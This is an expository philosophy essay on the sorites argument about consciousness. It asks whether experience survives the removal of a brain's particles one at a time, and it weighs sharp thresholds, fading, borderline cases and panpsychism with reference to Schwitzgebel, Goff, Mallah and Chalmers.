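# The sorites argument about experience: does it fade to zero as particles are removed?

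## The argument: removing a conscious system's particles one at a time

The sorites argument about experience is a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about where experience begins and ends. It starts with a conscious human being, whose particles are removed one at a time. A single particle seems too small to make the difference between some experience and none, so if there is experience before a removal, there should be experience after it. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a lone particle has experience. Most people reject that conclusion, but they disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and every way of stopping it creates a problem for some theory of the mind.

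A thing has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that thing, and a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel (1974), but examples make the idea clearer. In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks readers to look around, pinch the back of one hand, and think about whom they would bring back from the dead. The visual sensations, mild pain and passing thoughts share an obvious property. On standard views, knowledge a person isn't currently recalling lacks this property, as do the fine adjustments that keep a walking person upright. Experience in this sense does not require intelligence, language or self-awareness.

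Physicalism is the view that experience either is a physical or functional property or depends wholly on such properties. A state's functional properties concern what causes it and what it causes. Philip Goff, a philosopher who defends panpsychism, characterizes physicalists as positing neither experience nor special ingredients of experience at the fundamental level of nature. Property dualists hold that experience is a non-physical property of physical things, and that basic laws of nature connect it to their physical properties. On this view the brain, not a separate soul, has the experience, but a complete physical description of the brain would omit it.

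Panpsychists hold that experience exists throughout nature, and most versions of the view place it in the smallest particles. A panpsychist can still deny that a rock has experience and ascribe it only to the rock's fundamental parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* explains. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, add a second commitment, that human beings are conscious because the matter in them already is.

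### The heap

The argument takes its form from an ancient puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. After enough steps, it follows that a million grains do not make a heap. The reasoning also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap.

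Write $F$ for the property and $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_m$ for the items in the row. The argument is then

$$F a_1, \qquad \text{for every } i,\ \text{if } F a_i \text{ then } F a_{i+1}, \qquad \text{therefore } F a_m.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for an argument to count as a sorites. There must be a finite series of cases ordered along some dimension that decides whether a property applies, such as number of grains. Neighboring cases must differ only slightly. The property must apply to the first case but not to the last. The middle premise is that the property is tolerant, a term that goes back to Crispin Wright, which means that a difference that small never changes whether the property applies.

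Another version of the argument has no tolerance premise. If the first item in a row has the property and the last lacks it, then somewhere in the row an item that has it is next to one that does not. Ordinary speakers therefore seem bound both to accept and to deny that there is a line in the row.

### Building the series

Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Slippery Slope Arguments and Discretely Countable Subjects of Experience*, describes how to construct a sorites argument about experience. One starts with a system that obviously has experience, or one that obviously lacks it, imagines a chain of tiny changes leading to a disputed case, and points out how implausible it is that experience should suddenly disappear or appear at any one of them. His first example removes one molecule at a time from a human being until a single proton is left. He calls this a toy example and finds other series more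 attractive, such as the one from a fertilized egg to a baby. But the particle series has smaller steps, about as small as steps can be, and it ends with a proton, which panpsychists and everyone else disagree about whether to count as having experience.

It is simplest to count atoms, and to start from the brain. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and for counting purposes it may as well be water. Eighteen grams of water contain $6.02 \times 10^{23}$ molecules of three atoms each, so the brain has about

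$$\frac{1400}{18} \times 6.02 \times 10^{23} \times 3 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}$$

atoms, and the removal series has about $10^{26}$ steps. At a billion removals a second the job would take more than four billion years. Counting protons, neutrons and electrons separately would multiply the number by about nine and change nothing in the argument.

A series that long is not well defined until someone chooses the order of removal. A typical protein has several thousand atoms, so if atoms are removed at random, nearly every protein in the brain will have lost a few by the time a thousandth of the brain's atoms are gone, and the chemistry of the whole brain will have broken down. If the atoms are instead removed starting from one side, 99.9 percent of the tissue is still intact at the same count. Experience is very unlikely to last equally long in both cases, so there may be no single number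 of particles that experience needs. The downward argument needs only one order of removal, provided that no single step in it ends experience.

Peter Unger faced the same choice in his well-known argument that he does not exist, and he chose to remove the least important cell at each step. As Pruss (2024) points out in *Modal details in Unger's argument against his existence*, the argument requires that a person could survive this loss at every stage that repeated removal could reach. That is obvious for a healthy adult, but a body might be reduced to a state in which it can spare no cell. It might even be impossible to remove the least important cell without cutting through something vital. Pruss adds "necessarily" to the premises to make the argument valid, and he finds them much less obvious as a result. The particle argument has a similar problem. Our confidence that one atom makes no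 difference comes from thinking about intact brains, where one atom is one part in $10^{26}$, but when only four particles are left, removing one takes away a quarter of the system.

The series could be one brain that shrinks over time or a row of separate possible systems. A shrinking brain is easier to picture but harder to control. A reader of Pruss's post notes that the human body replaces more than three million cells a second, so a slow enough removal would be indistinguishable from ordinary turnover. Pruss suggests freezing the body first. That may work for an argument about existence, but a frozen brain presumably has no experience, so the first premise would be false before any particles are removed.

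The row of separate systems avoids these problems. Each member is a complete arrangement of particles that differs from its neighbor by one particle and is active for a second or so in whatever way its parts allow. No member has undergone surgery. Unlike Unger's argument, this one doesn't depend on whether successive members are the same person, because the only question about each member is whether it has any experience. The designer of the row can also supply from outside the blood and nerve signals that the missing parts would have delivered.

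Without that support, the person would very likely die early in the series, and experience would end there. But dying also takes many steps. Suppose that experience is clearly present through the first $10^{25}$ removals and clearly gone $10^{22}$ removals later. The puzzle then applies to those $10^{22}$ steps, where losing one atom seems as negligible as it did before. The same is true of Pruss's body with no cells to spare. Losing one cell may well kill it, but a typical human cell contains something like $10^{14}$ atoms, and the particle series removes them one at a time.

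### Two directions

Let $N$ be the number of particles in the intact brain, and let $E(n)$ mean that the system with $n$ particles has some experience. Three claims are each hard to give up:

1. $E(N)$: the intact brain has experience.
2. For every $n$ from 2 to $N$, if $E(n)$ then $E(n-1)$: taking away one particle never takes away the last of the experience.
3. Not $E(1)$: a single particle has no experience.

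Claim 2 is the tolerance premise, stated in terms of removal. Together with claim 1, it gives the downward argument. The brain with $N$ particles has experience, so the one with $N-1$ does too, and after $N-1$ steps so does the single particle. The upward argument uses claim 3 and the same premise, because "if $n$ particles have experience, so do $n-1$" is logically equivalent to "if $n-1$ particles have none, neither do $n$". It starts with one particle that has no experience, adds the others one at a time, and concludes that a living human brain has no experience. The same reasoning applies to every other human brain.

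So the tolerance premise alone is not an argument for panpsychism. It links the two ends of the series but doesn't settle whether to accept consciousness at the small end or deny it at the large end. Panpsychists have nevertheless long used it in what Roelofs and Buchanan call the continuity argument, which they trace from William James and William Clifford in the nineteenth century to David Chalmers, Goff and Hedda Hassel Mørch in recent decades. The argument usually concerns evolution and the growth of the fetus, which are both too gradual to offer a plausible moment at which consciousness begins.

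Claim 1 seems much safer than claim 3, which favors the downward direction. People can be wrong about whether other creatures have experience, but it is hard to conceive of being wrong about having any oneself, and nobody is comparably sure that a proton lacks it. Pruss similarly points out that Unger's own existence is far more evident to Unger than any premise about what happens to bodies with cells missing.

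A parallel argument about wheat would show that a single grain is a heap, but nobody accepts that conclusion. The usual diagnosis is that "heap" is vague, meaning that it can have borderline cases, and that tolerance somehow fails among them. In a 2018 post, Schwitzgebel accepts that slippery slopes mislead for vague words such as "red", but says that experience seems different. A visual field can shrink to one brief gray dot, but there seems to be a clean break between that dot and no visual experience at all. If that impression is right, experience is precise, meaning that it cannot have borderline cases, and the usual diagnosis of the heap argument does not apply to it.

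### The possible answers

Claims 1 to 3 cannot all be true, so answers can be sorted by which claim they deny. Schwitzgebel distinguishes four options. He has animals, plants and computers in mind, but the same options fit the removal series.

| Answer | What happens along the series | Claim it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Saltation (a sharp line) | Experience stops at one exact step | 2, at that step |
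| Indeterminacy | Clear cases above, clear non-cases below, borderline cases between | 2, though no particular step is clearly the false one |
| Panpsychism (everything) | Experience continues down to the last particle | 3 |
| Eliminativism (nothing) | There was never any experience | 1 |

The four possibilities cover every case. Either everything in the row has experience, or nothing does, or there is a division somewhere, and that division either has borderline cases or does not. Some philosophers of vagueness, the epistemicists, would object to the last step. They think that even "heap" has an exact boundary, which nobody can ever discover, so they regard borderline cases as a kind of ignorance. Schwitzgebel suggests that they ask instead whether "conscious" behaves more like "green" or more like "in the lowest orbital", a state that an electron is either in or not (leaving aside quantum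 superposition).

People new to the puzzle tend to give one of three other answers: experience stops at a hard threshold, it dwindles by fractions, or it never existed. The first is saltation. The third is eliminativism or the closely related illusionism, which adds that people are disposed to judge that they have experience. The second has no separate row in the table because any fraction of experience above zero is still some experience.

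Someone who says that experience fades as particles are removed must still choose among three possibilities. First, the amount of experience may be proportional to the fraction of particles remaining, $n/N$. A single particle then has about $10^{-26}$ of a person's experience, which is not zero, so this view implies panpsychism. Second, the amount may reach zero at some number $k$ and grow evenly above it. The system with $k+1$ particles then has a minute amount of experience and the system with $k$ has none, so there is still a sharp threshold, though a very low one. Third, it may become indeterminate near the bottom whether the amount is above zero.

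Panpsychists usually say that experience fades. In Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism*, Goff describes a light that dims from humans through horses, chickens, insects and bacteria to electrons and quarks without ever going out. Schwitzgebel's "everything" is a stronger claim, since it covers every system in the series, while most panpsychists are committed only to the particles having experience. A panpsychist who thinks that only some collections of particles have an experience of their own faces the same choice between a sharp line and a blurred one, further up the series.

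### Vague content, borderline experience and plain uncertainty

A borderline experience would be a case in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is anything it is like at all. This is easy to confuse with an experience that has vague content, where there is definitely something it is like. Schwitzgebel's examples of vague content are picturing a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles, and seeing a line of print in the corner of the eye without seeing which words are there. The haze of half-waking, as people ordinarily remember it, is also an experience of this kind. A system far down the removal series might have a dim and shapeless experience, but that would still be a clear "yes" in claim 1's sense.

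Uncertainty is different again, because it belongs to whoever is judging. Roelofs and Buchanan describe a ranking that most people seem to share, in which awake adults are certainly conscious, other mammals and birds probably are, and fish, flies and fetuses could go either way. Trees and bacteria come last, as almost certainly not conscious. Confidence falls gradually along this ranking, and it would also fall gradually as particles are removed. We should expect this even if experience stops at an exact step, as long as nobody knows which one. The probability that the system with $n$ particles has experience is then the probability that the threshold lies at or below $n$, which declines smoothly as $n$ gets smaller.

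The same thought somewhat weakens the tolerance premise. Suppose there is exactly one threshold, and it is equally likely to be at any of the $10^{26}$ steps. Then the chance that any given step makes no difference is $1 - 10^{-26}$, but the chance that no step makes a difference is zero. A person could therefore reasonably judge each removal harmless, even though the general claim that every removal is harmless is false.

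## A sharp threshold: one particle makes the difference

A defender of a sharp threshold rejects the tolerance premise. On this view, at some point in the removal series, a system with $k$ particles has experience and the next, with $k-1$ particles, has none, with no indeterminate cases. The argument for this is better than it looks, though few people find it believable when they first hear it.

### Why there might be a threshold

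Experience seems to be either present or absent. Jonathan Simon, who argues that experience is precise, compares it to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light. He accepts that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but the person still definitely feels something. If experience works like this, a series of systems in which the first has experience and the last does not must contain an exact point where experience stops.

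Property dualists have a further reason to expect an exact boundary. Philosophers call a property "natural" to the degree that the things sharing it really resemble one another. Zimmerman (2020) argues that vague words such as "bald" and "tall" can pick out fairly natural properties but never perfectly natural ones, because things that share a vague property resemble each other only imprecisely. Property dualists count experience among the world's basic properties, so if basic properties are perfectly natural, experience must have an exact boundary.

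Nature also contains some real discontinuities. An electron bound in an atom changes its energy in jumps. A helium-4 atom has one more neutron than a helium-3 atom, and because of that neutron, liquid helium-4 starts to flow without friction at about 2.2 degrees above absolute zero, while liquid helium-3 must be cooled to within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero.

In a larger system, one particle can change the outcome. Whether a neuron fires may depend on whether a few protein channels in its membrane open, and the effects of its firing can spread. According to Peter Carruthers's post *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), activity in the human brain either reaches the level at which it "ignites" and becomes available throughout the brain, or it doesn't. So one missing atom could determine whether a system in the removal series ignites during its second of activity. But this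 doesn't settle how much ignition is needed for experience, or how large the network must be. Carruthers thinks the situation is very different when one compares species.

The most general argument for a cut-off comes from classical logic, on which every system in the series either has experience or does not. Let $m$ be the largest number of particles for which the system has no experience. There must be such a number, because the series is finite and a single particle has no experience. The intact brain does have experience, so $m$ is smaller than $N$. The system with $m+1$ particles must then have experience too, or $m$ would not have been the largest such number. Therefore

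$$\text{not } E(m) \quad \text{and} \quad E(m+1).$$

The proof doesn't give the value of $m$. It also doesn't show that there is only one cut-off, since experience could come and go several times among the systems with fewer than $m$ particles. The same proof works equally well for heaps and baldness, so many philosophers doubt that it shows anything deep about experience. Some of them keep classical logic but hold that "there is a cut-off" can be true even though no statement naming a particular cut-off is true. On their view, the location of the cut-off is indeterminate, so the proof supports a sharp threshold less than it seems to.

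Epistemicists accept a sharp cut-off in every sorites case, including the heap. Timothy Williamson, whose *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defense of the view, holds that people's use of a word gives it an exact boundary, but in such a complicated way that nobody can work out where it is. Someone who guessed the right number of grains would still not know it, because slightly different habits of speech would have moved the boundary by one grain, and the person would have made the same guess.

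One way to extend this to experience is to treat the word "experience" like "heap". Many almost identical physical properties could be what the word means, and the way people use it happens to determine which one. The other way is to hold that the boundary exists in nature, however people use the word. We still couldn't find it, because the systems on either side would behave the same way and give the same answers about their own experience. The light comparison suggests a boundary in nature, but that view is much harder to defend.

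### Lot's wife and the balloon

In Genesis, God turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt. In *Orthodox Property Dualism + The Linguistic Theory of Vagueness = Panpsychism* (2014), Goff imagines God doing this by slightly adjusting one fundamental particle, then another, until only salt is left. Most people would say that Lot's wife has experience and that the salt has none. Goff argues separately that property dualists must treat experience as precise. If it is precise, then somewhere in the series are two adjacent stages that differ only by a slight adjustment to one particle, but one has experience and the other has none.

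If property dualism is true, the basic laws linking experience to physical properties would therefore have to be so exact that the slightest change to the smallest particle could determine whether a large object has any experience. Goff calls this the Implausible Consequence.

To show why it is implausible, he describes a blue balloon that suddenly turns pink when it is about two-thirds inflated. It turns pink at exactly the same point when he lets the air out and tries again, but other balloons from the packet don't. After many experiments he discovers that a blue balloon turns pink if it consists of 42 percent of one kind of elastic, 38 percent of a second and 20 percent of a third, and if its thickness and diameter have certain values, exact to a tiny fraction of a millimeter. Goff grants that this could be a basic law in some very strange world, but anyone who found such a regularity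 in ours would look for more general laws to explain it. A law that gave the exact physical conditions for experience in a brain would contain far more of these arbitrary specifications, so Goff thinks we should avoid believing in one if we possibly can.

Goff argues that the problem remains even if the particles stop forming a single object at some point, leaving nothing to have the experience. If the object and its experience end at the same step, the laws about when particles form an object must be precise to one particle, which is just as implausible. If the experience ends while the object still exists, the original problem returns.

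Goff concludes that property dualists who locate vagueness in language should become panpsychists. But he limits the argument when he considers a series like the removal series. He finds it implausible that removing one particle from a conscious object made of seven billion could end its experience, but he sees nothing implausible in a basic law that requires at least four particles for experience.

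### How arbitrary is the boundary?

A rough calculation shows why the number of particles matters. Picking out one item from a list of $M$ takes about $\log_2 M$ yes-or-no answers, or bits. For a brain of $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ atoms,

$$\log_2 (1.4 \times 10^{26}) \approx 86.9,$$

so it takes 87 bits to name one cut-off. If the threshold lies somewhere lower, it takes fewer.

| Where the threshold lies | Possible cut-offs | Bits needed to name one |
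|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a human brain | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 87 |
| Within the last cell | $10^{14}$ | 47 |
| Within Goff's object of seven billion particles | $7 \times 10^{9}$ | 33 |
| Within the last protein | about 5,000 | 13 |
| Within the last eight particles | 8 | 3 |

A law that required four particles would therefore contain very little arbitrary detail. (A round number such as $10^{25}$ would also be easy to state, but nobody has a reason to expect experience to begin at a round number.)

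The count is only a small part of what the law would have to specify. A jug of water weighing 1.4 kilograms has about as many atoms as a brain, so the law must also distinguish between arrangements. In Goff's salt series, the number of particles never changes; only their arrangement does. Even if we start with one brain and only choose which atoms to keep, there are $2^{1.4 \times 10^{26}}$ possible remnants. No basic law could list them all and mark the ones with experience, so it would have to be a formula.

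A defender of a threshold has a good reply, because a short formula can produce an exact boundary without mentioning it. A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, can't support itself if its mass exceeds about 1.4 times the Sun's. That is roughly $1.7 \times 10^{57}$ protons and neutrons, a number that appears in no law of physics but follows from the star's composition and a few constants. Similarly, a law might say that a system has experience whenever some physical quantity $Q$ reaches a value $q$. Each order of removing particles would then have its own exact cut-off, though the law would contain only $Q$ and $q$.

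Goff considers something similar in a footnote. Russellian monists hold that experience arises from more basic qualities of matter, which on some versions of the view are not themselves experiences. They might explain an exact boundary with simple laws about those qualities. Goff concedes that his argument has less force against them, but he still finds it quite implausible that one particle among billions could determine whether a brain has any experience.

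The value $q$ might have no explanation, but physics already contains about two dozen constants that nobody can derive from anything deeper. One of them, the fine-structure constant, sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists have measured it to roughly ten significant digits, or about 33 bits, so three numbers like it would hold more information than the brain's cut-off. The objection that any particular value of $q$ is wildly improbable isn't enough either, because every ticket in a large lottery is unlikely to win and one of them still does.

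I think this reply greatly weakens the objection from the 87 bits but doesn't fully answer it. The constants of physics apply to all matter and help explain a huge range of observations, whereas $q$ would only set where experience starts, and no measurement could check its value. The balloon law seems absurd partly for the same reason, since its numbers explain only when certain balloons turn pink.

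Simon's commentary on Goff's paper raises a different difficulty. There may be a precise concept for the exact experience Goff is having right now. If it is implausible that a tiny movement of one electron could decide whether he is having that exact experience, then by Goff's reasoning no such movement ever ends it, and his experience can never change. Goff answers that one experience can gradually turn into another, as when a sad mood becomes a happy one or someone molds a cube of plasticine into a sphere. He argues that losing experience altogether would be more like an object ceasing to have any shape.

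This answer seems right, but it changes the objection. Laws that link each exact experience to an exact physical state already have to be sensitive to single particles, so a threshold can't be faulted for its extreme precision, only for its sudden jump. William Robinson, another commentator on the paper, reads the argument this way, as an application of Leibniz's principle that nature makes no leaps. He also restates it in terms of brain activity, since property dualists usually connect experience to what neurons do rather than directly to what they are made of. He says it is implausible that slowing one neuron from 50 firings a second to 49 could make the difference between some experience and none.

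### How big is the jump?

If there is a jump, it could be large or small. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that both possibilities lead to trouble.

He calls the first the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View. Water gets colder without changing much and then freezes. A wooden beam bends a little more with each added weight and then snaps. Perhaps experience likewise appears all at once, and in a rich form, when its physical basis reaches a certain level. One problem is that freezing and snapping have intermediate stages, and so presumably does any ordinary change in a brain. A perfectly sharp change in experience would then be more abrupt than the physical change underlying it.

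Schwitzgebel's main objection is that if experience appeared suddenly, we would expect equally dramatic changes in memory, attention, behavior and brain activity at the same moment. When water freezes, for example, many of its properties change together, so that you can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on top. Waking up does involve many such changes, but it isn't the boundary of experience, because people have experiences when they dream. Nor do we find a sharp break between animals with a full set of relevant abilities and animals with none, or a moment in a child's development when everything changes at once. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical of human brains, as some laboratory work suggests. But a sharp threshold requires that there never be a borderline case, which is a much stronger claim.

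A defender can respond that experience changes abruptly while everything else changes slowly. Suppose that the system with $k$ particles feels severe pain and groans. Unless removing one more particle happens to set off some cascade, the system with $k-1$ particles groans in the same way but feels nothing. Experience would then make almost no difference to what a system does. Schwitzgebel adds that this separates experience both from its supposed physical basis and from the evidence we use to detect it. Most physicalists will object to these results, but they may not bother the property dualists who already believe that experience has no physical effects.

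The second possibility is that experience begins with a tiny amount. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. A person with one cent can buy hardly more than a person with nothing, but having some money is still clearly different from having none. A sea anemone might have about $1.50 worth of experience, such as a faint urge to pull away from something harmful, while a human being is a millionaire. In a 2021 blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher Charles Siewert with the image of a visual field that shrinks to a gray dot and then vanishes. On the penny view, the dot's disappearance is a sharp change, but we shouldn't expect it to have noticeable effects.

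It is hard to find a creature with only a tiny amount of experience. A lizard can see quite well. If it has visual experience at all, that experience is presumably much more detailed than one gray dot, and it would be strange for a lizard to have experience but no visual experience. The same goes for ants and snails, which also sense a good deal. To find something simple enough, we have to keep considering simpler things, and Schwitzgebel notes that this kind of reasoning led Chalmers toward panpsychism, by way of the thermostat, which registers only whether it is too cold. Otherwise, we must suppose that some moderately complex animal senses a great deal but experiences almost nothing. A compromise, on which experience starts with a somewhat larger amount, has both problems in a milder form.

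Defenders of the penny view can make a reply here that they can't make about real animals, because the removal series can include systems that evolution never produced. If we choose the order carefully, we can remove hearing, touch, memory and most of vision before removing any part of what supports the last gray dot. But even if a single cell supported that dot, we would still need 47 bits to specify which removal ends it. To make the boundary much less arbitrary, we have to place it among systems with very few particles. Schwitzgebel's search for a simple enough creature and Goff's exception for four particles therefore both move the threshold toward fewer particles. A threshold at four particles is easy to state, but it means that things far simpler than thermostats could have experience.

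### The cost to a physicalist

Physicalists can avoid one part of Goff's objection because they do not need an extra law connecting brains with experience. If experience is the property of having at least a certain amount of $Q$, it begins at that amount by definition, just as a marathon has its exact length by definition and not because of a law of nature.

But we still need to explain why experience is that property and not a very similar one. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists several physical properties that might be the basis of experience, including widespread brain activity, the frequency of neural oscillations, neural feedback loops and the integration of information. All of them come in degrees, so any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about Daniel Dennett's theory that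 a mental state is conscious if it has enough "fame in the brain", meaning that enough other processes can use it. The theory doesn't specify exactly how many processes must be able to use it, which ones, or for how long. Other theories appeal to flexible learning or to a creature's ability to represent itself, which also come in degrees.

A physicalist could adopt epistemicism and say that the word "experience" has an exact but unknowable boundary. Schwitzgebel considers a version of this in a footnote, with a long list of properties, each requiring slightly more of the graded basis than the one before, and exactly one of which is experience. If something important changes when a system acquires that property, we should be able to find evidence of the change. If nothing important changes, there is no reason to care about that property more than its neighbors on the list. Experience would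 then have an exact boundary only in the sense that baldness does, and a system just below the boundary would not lack anything important.

That is a serious drawback for people who believed in a threshold because having experience seemed completely different from having none. To keep that difference, a physicalist would need to identify experience with an all-or-nothing physical property, such as an electron's energy level, and none of the candidates in the review is all-or-nothing.

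## Experience that shrinks by fractions

If the physical basis of experience comes in degrees, perhaps experience does too. Removing each particle would then take away a tiny fraction of the person's experience, so a rich inner life would never vanish all at once. How well this answers the sorites argument depends on what is supposed to shrink and what happens at the end of the process.

### What could shrink

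An experience can become less rich, as when fog reduces a street to a few gray shapes, or less vivid, as when a painkiller dulls a toothache. It can also lose parts. Someone who goes deaf, for example, may still see as well as before. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) adds a less familiar possibility, that there could be less of the same experience. He argues that if two brains are in exactly the same state of pain, there is twice as much pain as with one, although neither pain feels any worse. He thinks this total can also change by a fraction.

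Experiences vary in richness and vividness, but this doesn't show that experience itself comes in degrees. In *The Light & the Room*, Andrew Lee points out that trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, yet one tree is not more of a tree than another. In the popular image of consciousness as an inner light, Lee takes the light to stand for whatever makes a creature feel any way at all, and the lit room to stand for the particular way it feels. An experience that loses detail would then be like a room that loses furniture while the light stays just as bright.

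In Simon's comparison, a dimmed lamp is still on. Lee compares consciousness to mass. Some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has any mass is never a matter of degree. The word "conscious" may work similarly. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that it sometimes functions as a minimal-standard adjective, which applies to anything that has more than a zero amount of the relevant property. "Wet" is such an adjective, because a partly wet table is wet, whereas a partly full glass is not full. On that reading, anything slightly conscious is conscious.

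People who say that experience fades may well be right that it comes in degrees. Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) defends the idea against the main objections and concludes that most theories of consciousness imply it. But experience could come in degrees whether or not it ever reaches zero.

### The last step

Let $a(n)$ be the amount of experience in the system with $n$ particles, on a scale where the intact brain has 1 and a system with no experience has 0. If every system in the series has a positive amount, then $a(1) > 0$ and a single particle has experience. If some system has none, the proof of a cut-off from classical logic applies again. With $j$ as the largest number for which $a(j) = 0$, it gives

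$$a(j+1) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a(j) = 0.$$

One particle then makes the difference between some experience and none. The argument requires each system to have a definite amount of experience, though that amount need not fall steadily. Someone who believes in borderline experience will deny that every system has a definite amount.

What fading changes is the size of the last drop. For a brain of $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ atoms, some simple rules give these results:

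| Rule for the amount $a(n)$ | Smallest positive amount | Where experience ends |
|---|---|---|
| $n/N$ | $7 \times 10^{-27}$ | Never |
| $2n/N - 1$, but zero from $N/2$ down | $1.4 \times 10^{-26}$ | At half a brain |
| $(2n/N - 1)^2$, but zero from $N/2$ down | $2 \times 10^{-52}$ | At half a brain |
| $\dfrac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$ | $10^{-52}$ | At a single particle |

On the second rule, the amount falls twice as fast as on the first and reaches zero when $7 \times 10^{25}$ particles remain. The drop that ends experience is the same size as every earlier drop, so its size doesn't set it apart. Squaring the rule makes the last drop smaller by another 26 orders of magnitude. Further adjustments can make it arbitrarily small, but not zero.

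A tiny final drop in experience answers the objection that nature makes no leaps, but it doesn't explain why experience should reach zero at half a brain rather than at a third. The fourth rule gives a reason for experience to be zero at one particle, because it counts pairs of particles and a single particle has no partner. However, two particles then have some experience. For experience to end at a much larger number of particles, the rule needs a specified cutoff.

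### Does continuity forbid a threshold?

The online essay *Mind is uncountable* defends mind-body continuity, a general principle behind the idea of fading. The principle is that tiny physical changes should go with tiny mental changes. Suppose a surgeon divides an awake patient's brain in half, cutting one nerve fiber at a time. If the patient has one experience at the start and two at the end, then either a single fiber made the difference, which continuity rules out, or there were stages in between. The essay argues for continuity on the grounds that a huge mental change could otherwise have almost no effect on the physical world.

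Readers objected that one missing atom could stop a neuron from firing, with large effects on the rest of the brain. The essay's author partly conceded this. Events within about a tenth of a second of each other can seem simultaneous, so a moment of experience may last long enough for the brain to amplify a tiny difference. But brain imaging should then detect the amplified difference. This leaves the more modest principle that experience doesn't jump unless brain activity does.

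Even the original principle doesn't exclude a threshold. The essay proposes to define continuity as mathematicians do: for any mental change, however small, there is a physical change small enough to produce a smaller one. Let $x$ be the fraction of the brain that remains, and pretend that matter is infinitely divisible. The second rule in the table becomes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1),$$

which is continuous everywhere, including at $x = 1/2$, where experience stops. The amount never jumps, although the answer to "is there any experience?" does.

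So it matters how we measure the difference between $10^{-26}$ of an experience and none. If that is a tiny mental difference, experience can end at an exact point without violating continuity. If the difference between some experience and none is always large, however faint the experience, then continuity rules out an exact end. But measuring the difference this way makes continuity a much stronger principle, and ordinary examples of gradual change don't support it.

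### Taking parts out of a working brain

Jacques Mallah makes the fullest case for shrinking experience in *The partial brain thought experiment*. He calls himself a reductive functionalist, meaning roughly that he thinks the mind is nothing more than what the brain's parts do. He imagines removing components from a brain while sending the rest exactly the signals that the missing components would have sent. The remaining part then works just as it would have in the whole brain.

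Mallah argues that experience can't stay the same throughout the removal of particles, because eventually no brain is left. He also finds it implausible that experience would vanish suddenly, so he concludes that there must be less and less of it. He thinks it can become more partial, losing one part while others remain, without having to become faint.

His example is mental arithmetic. An intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and registers that it didn't need to carry a one. A partial brain that lacks whatever handled the units adds 2-something and 4-something, gets 6-something, and also registers that it didn't need to carry. As far as it can tell, it has completed a two-digit sum, but it knows nothing about 3 plus 5 making 8. Similarly, if the visual system is gone but the centers for higher-order beliefs remain, the partial brain will believe that it sees. Nothing in it can detect the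 loss, because all its working parts receive their usual signals.

Mallah concludes that there is no unified "mind's eye" that surveys all of experience and would notice a gap. He also uses the example against Mark Bishop, who argued that computation can't be the basis of experience. Bishop imagined replacing a computer's components with dummies that run through a fixed sequence of states, whatever signals they receive. If experience survived every replacement, the final system would have it without computing anything. Mallah replies that, for someone who thinks computation matters, a dummy component is equivalent to a missing one. Experience would therefore dwindle during Bishop's replacements, as it does when parts are removed.

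In the arithmetic example, it matters where the signals come from. Suppose the sum is 27 plus 45. The tens part needs a signal to carry a one, because 7 plus 5 is more than 9. If a computer works this out as the brain runs, it has replaced the missing part, and it may be an open question whether the computer has the missing experience. The case is clearer if the signal comes from a recording or occurs by pure luck. Mallah accepts that the required signals would normally be very improbable.

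The example is also about knowledge, which Mallah chose because it is easier to think about than experience. Showing that knowledge is missing doesn't by itself show that experience is missing. Lee describes higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when another mental state represents it. On some versions, a brain that represented itself as seeing might have a visual experience even without a visual system, but Mallah's argument works only if the experience depends on the part he removed.

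Mallah's description of the middle of the series is still plausible. A brain that loses its visual system but keeps its hearing probably does lose one part of its experience and keep another. The end of the series is harder to explain, because if experience becomes more partial, then at some stage one part remains, and later none does. Parts come in whole numbers, so losing the last one is a bigger change than the drops of $10^{-26}$ in the table. Mallah allows that the remaining experience might become "fuzzy" as components are removed. The last part could then fade too, but the same question arises about the last step of the fading. He assumes that experience wouldn't vanish suddenly, which a defender of a sharp threshold would reject.

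### Replacing parts instead of removing them

Mallah was responding to the best-known argument against fading. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. The system's functional organization stays the same throughout, so its behavior does too. If the all-silicon version nevertheless feels nothing, experience must either disappear suddenly or fade along the way.

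Chalmers finds sudden disappearance bizarre, because switching between one neuron and the chip that replaces it could turn a whole field of experience on and off. He considers the objection that small causes often have large effects in nature. He replies that in those cases the effect still depends continuously on the cause, whereas a sudden disappearance would need a jump in the basic laws.

To test whether experience could fade gradually, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway through the series. Joe is at a basketball game, where he admires the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only pale pink and murky brown. He may complain about the noise while hearing only a distant rumble. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational being whose mental mechanisms are all working could be so mistaken.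 He concludes that experience wouldn't fade and that the silicon version would have it too.

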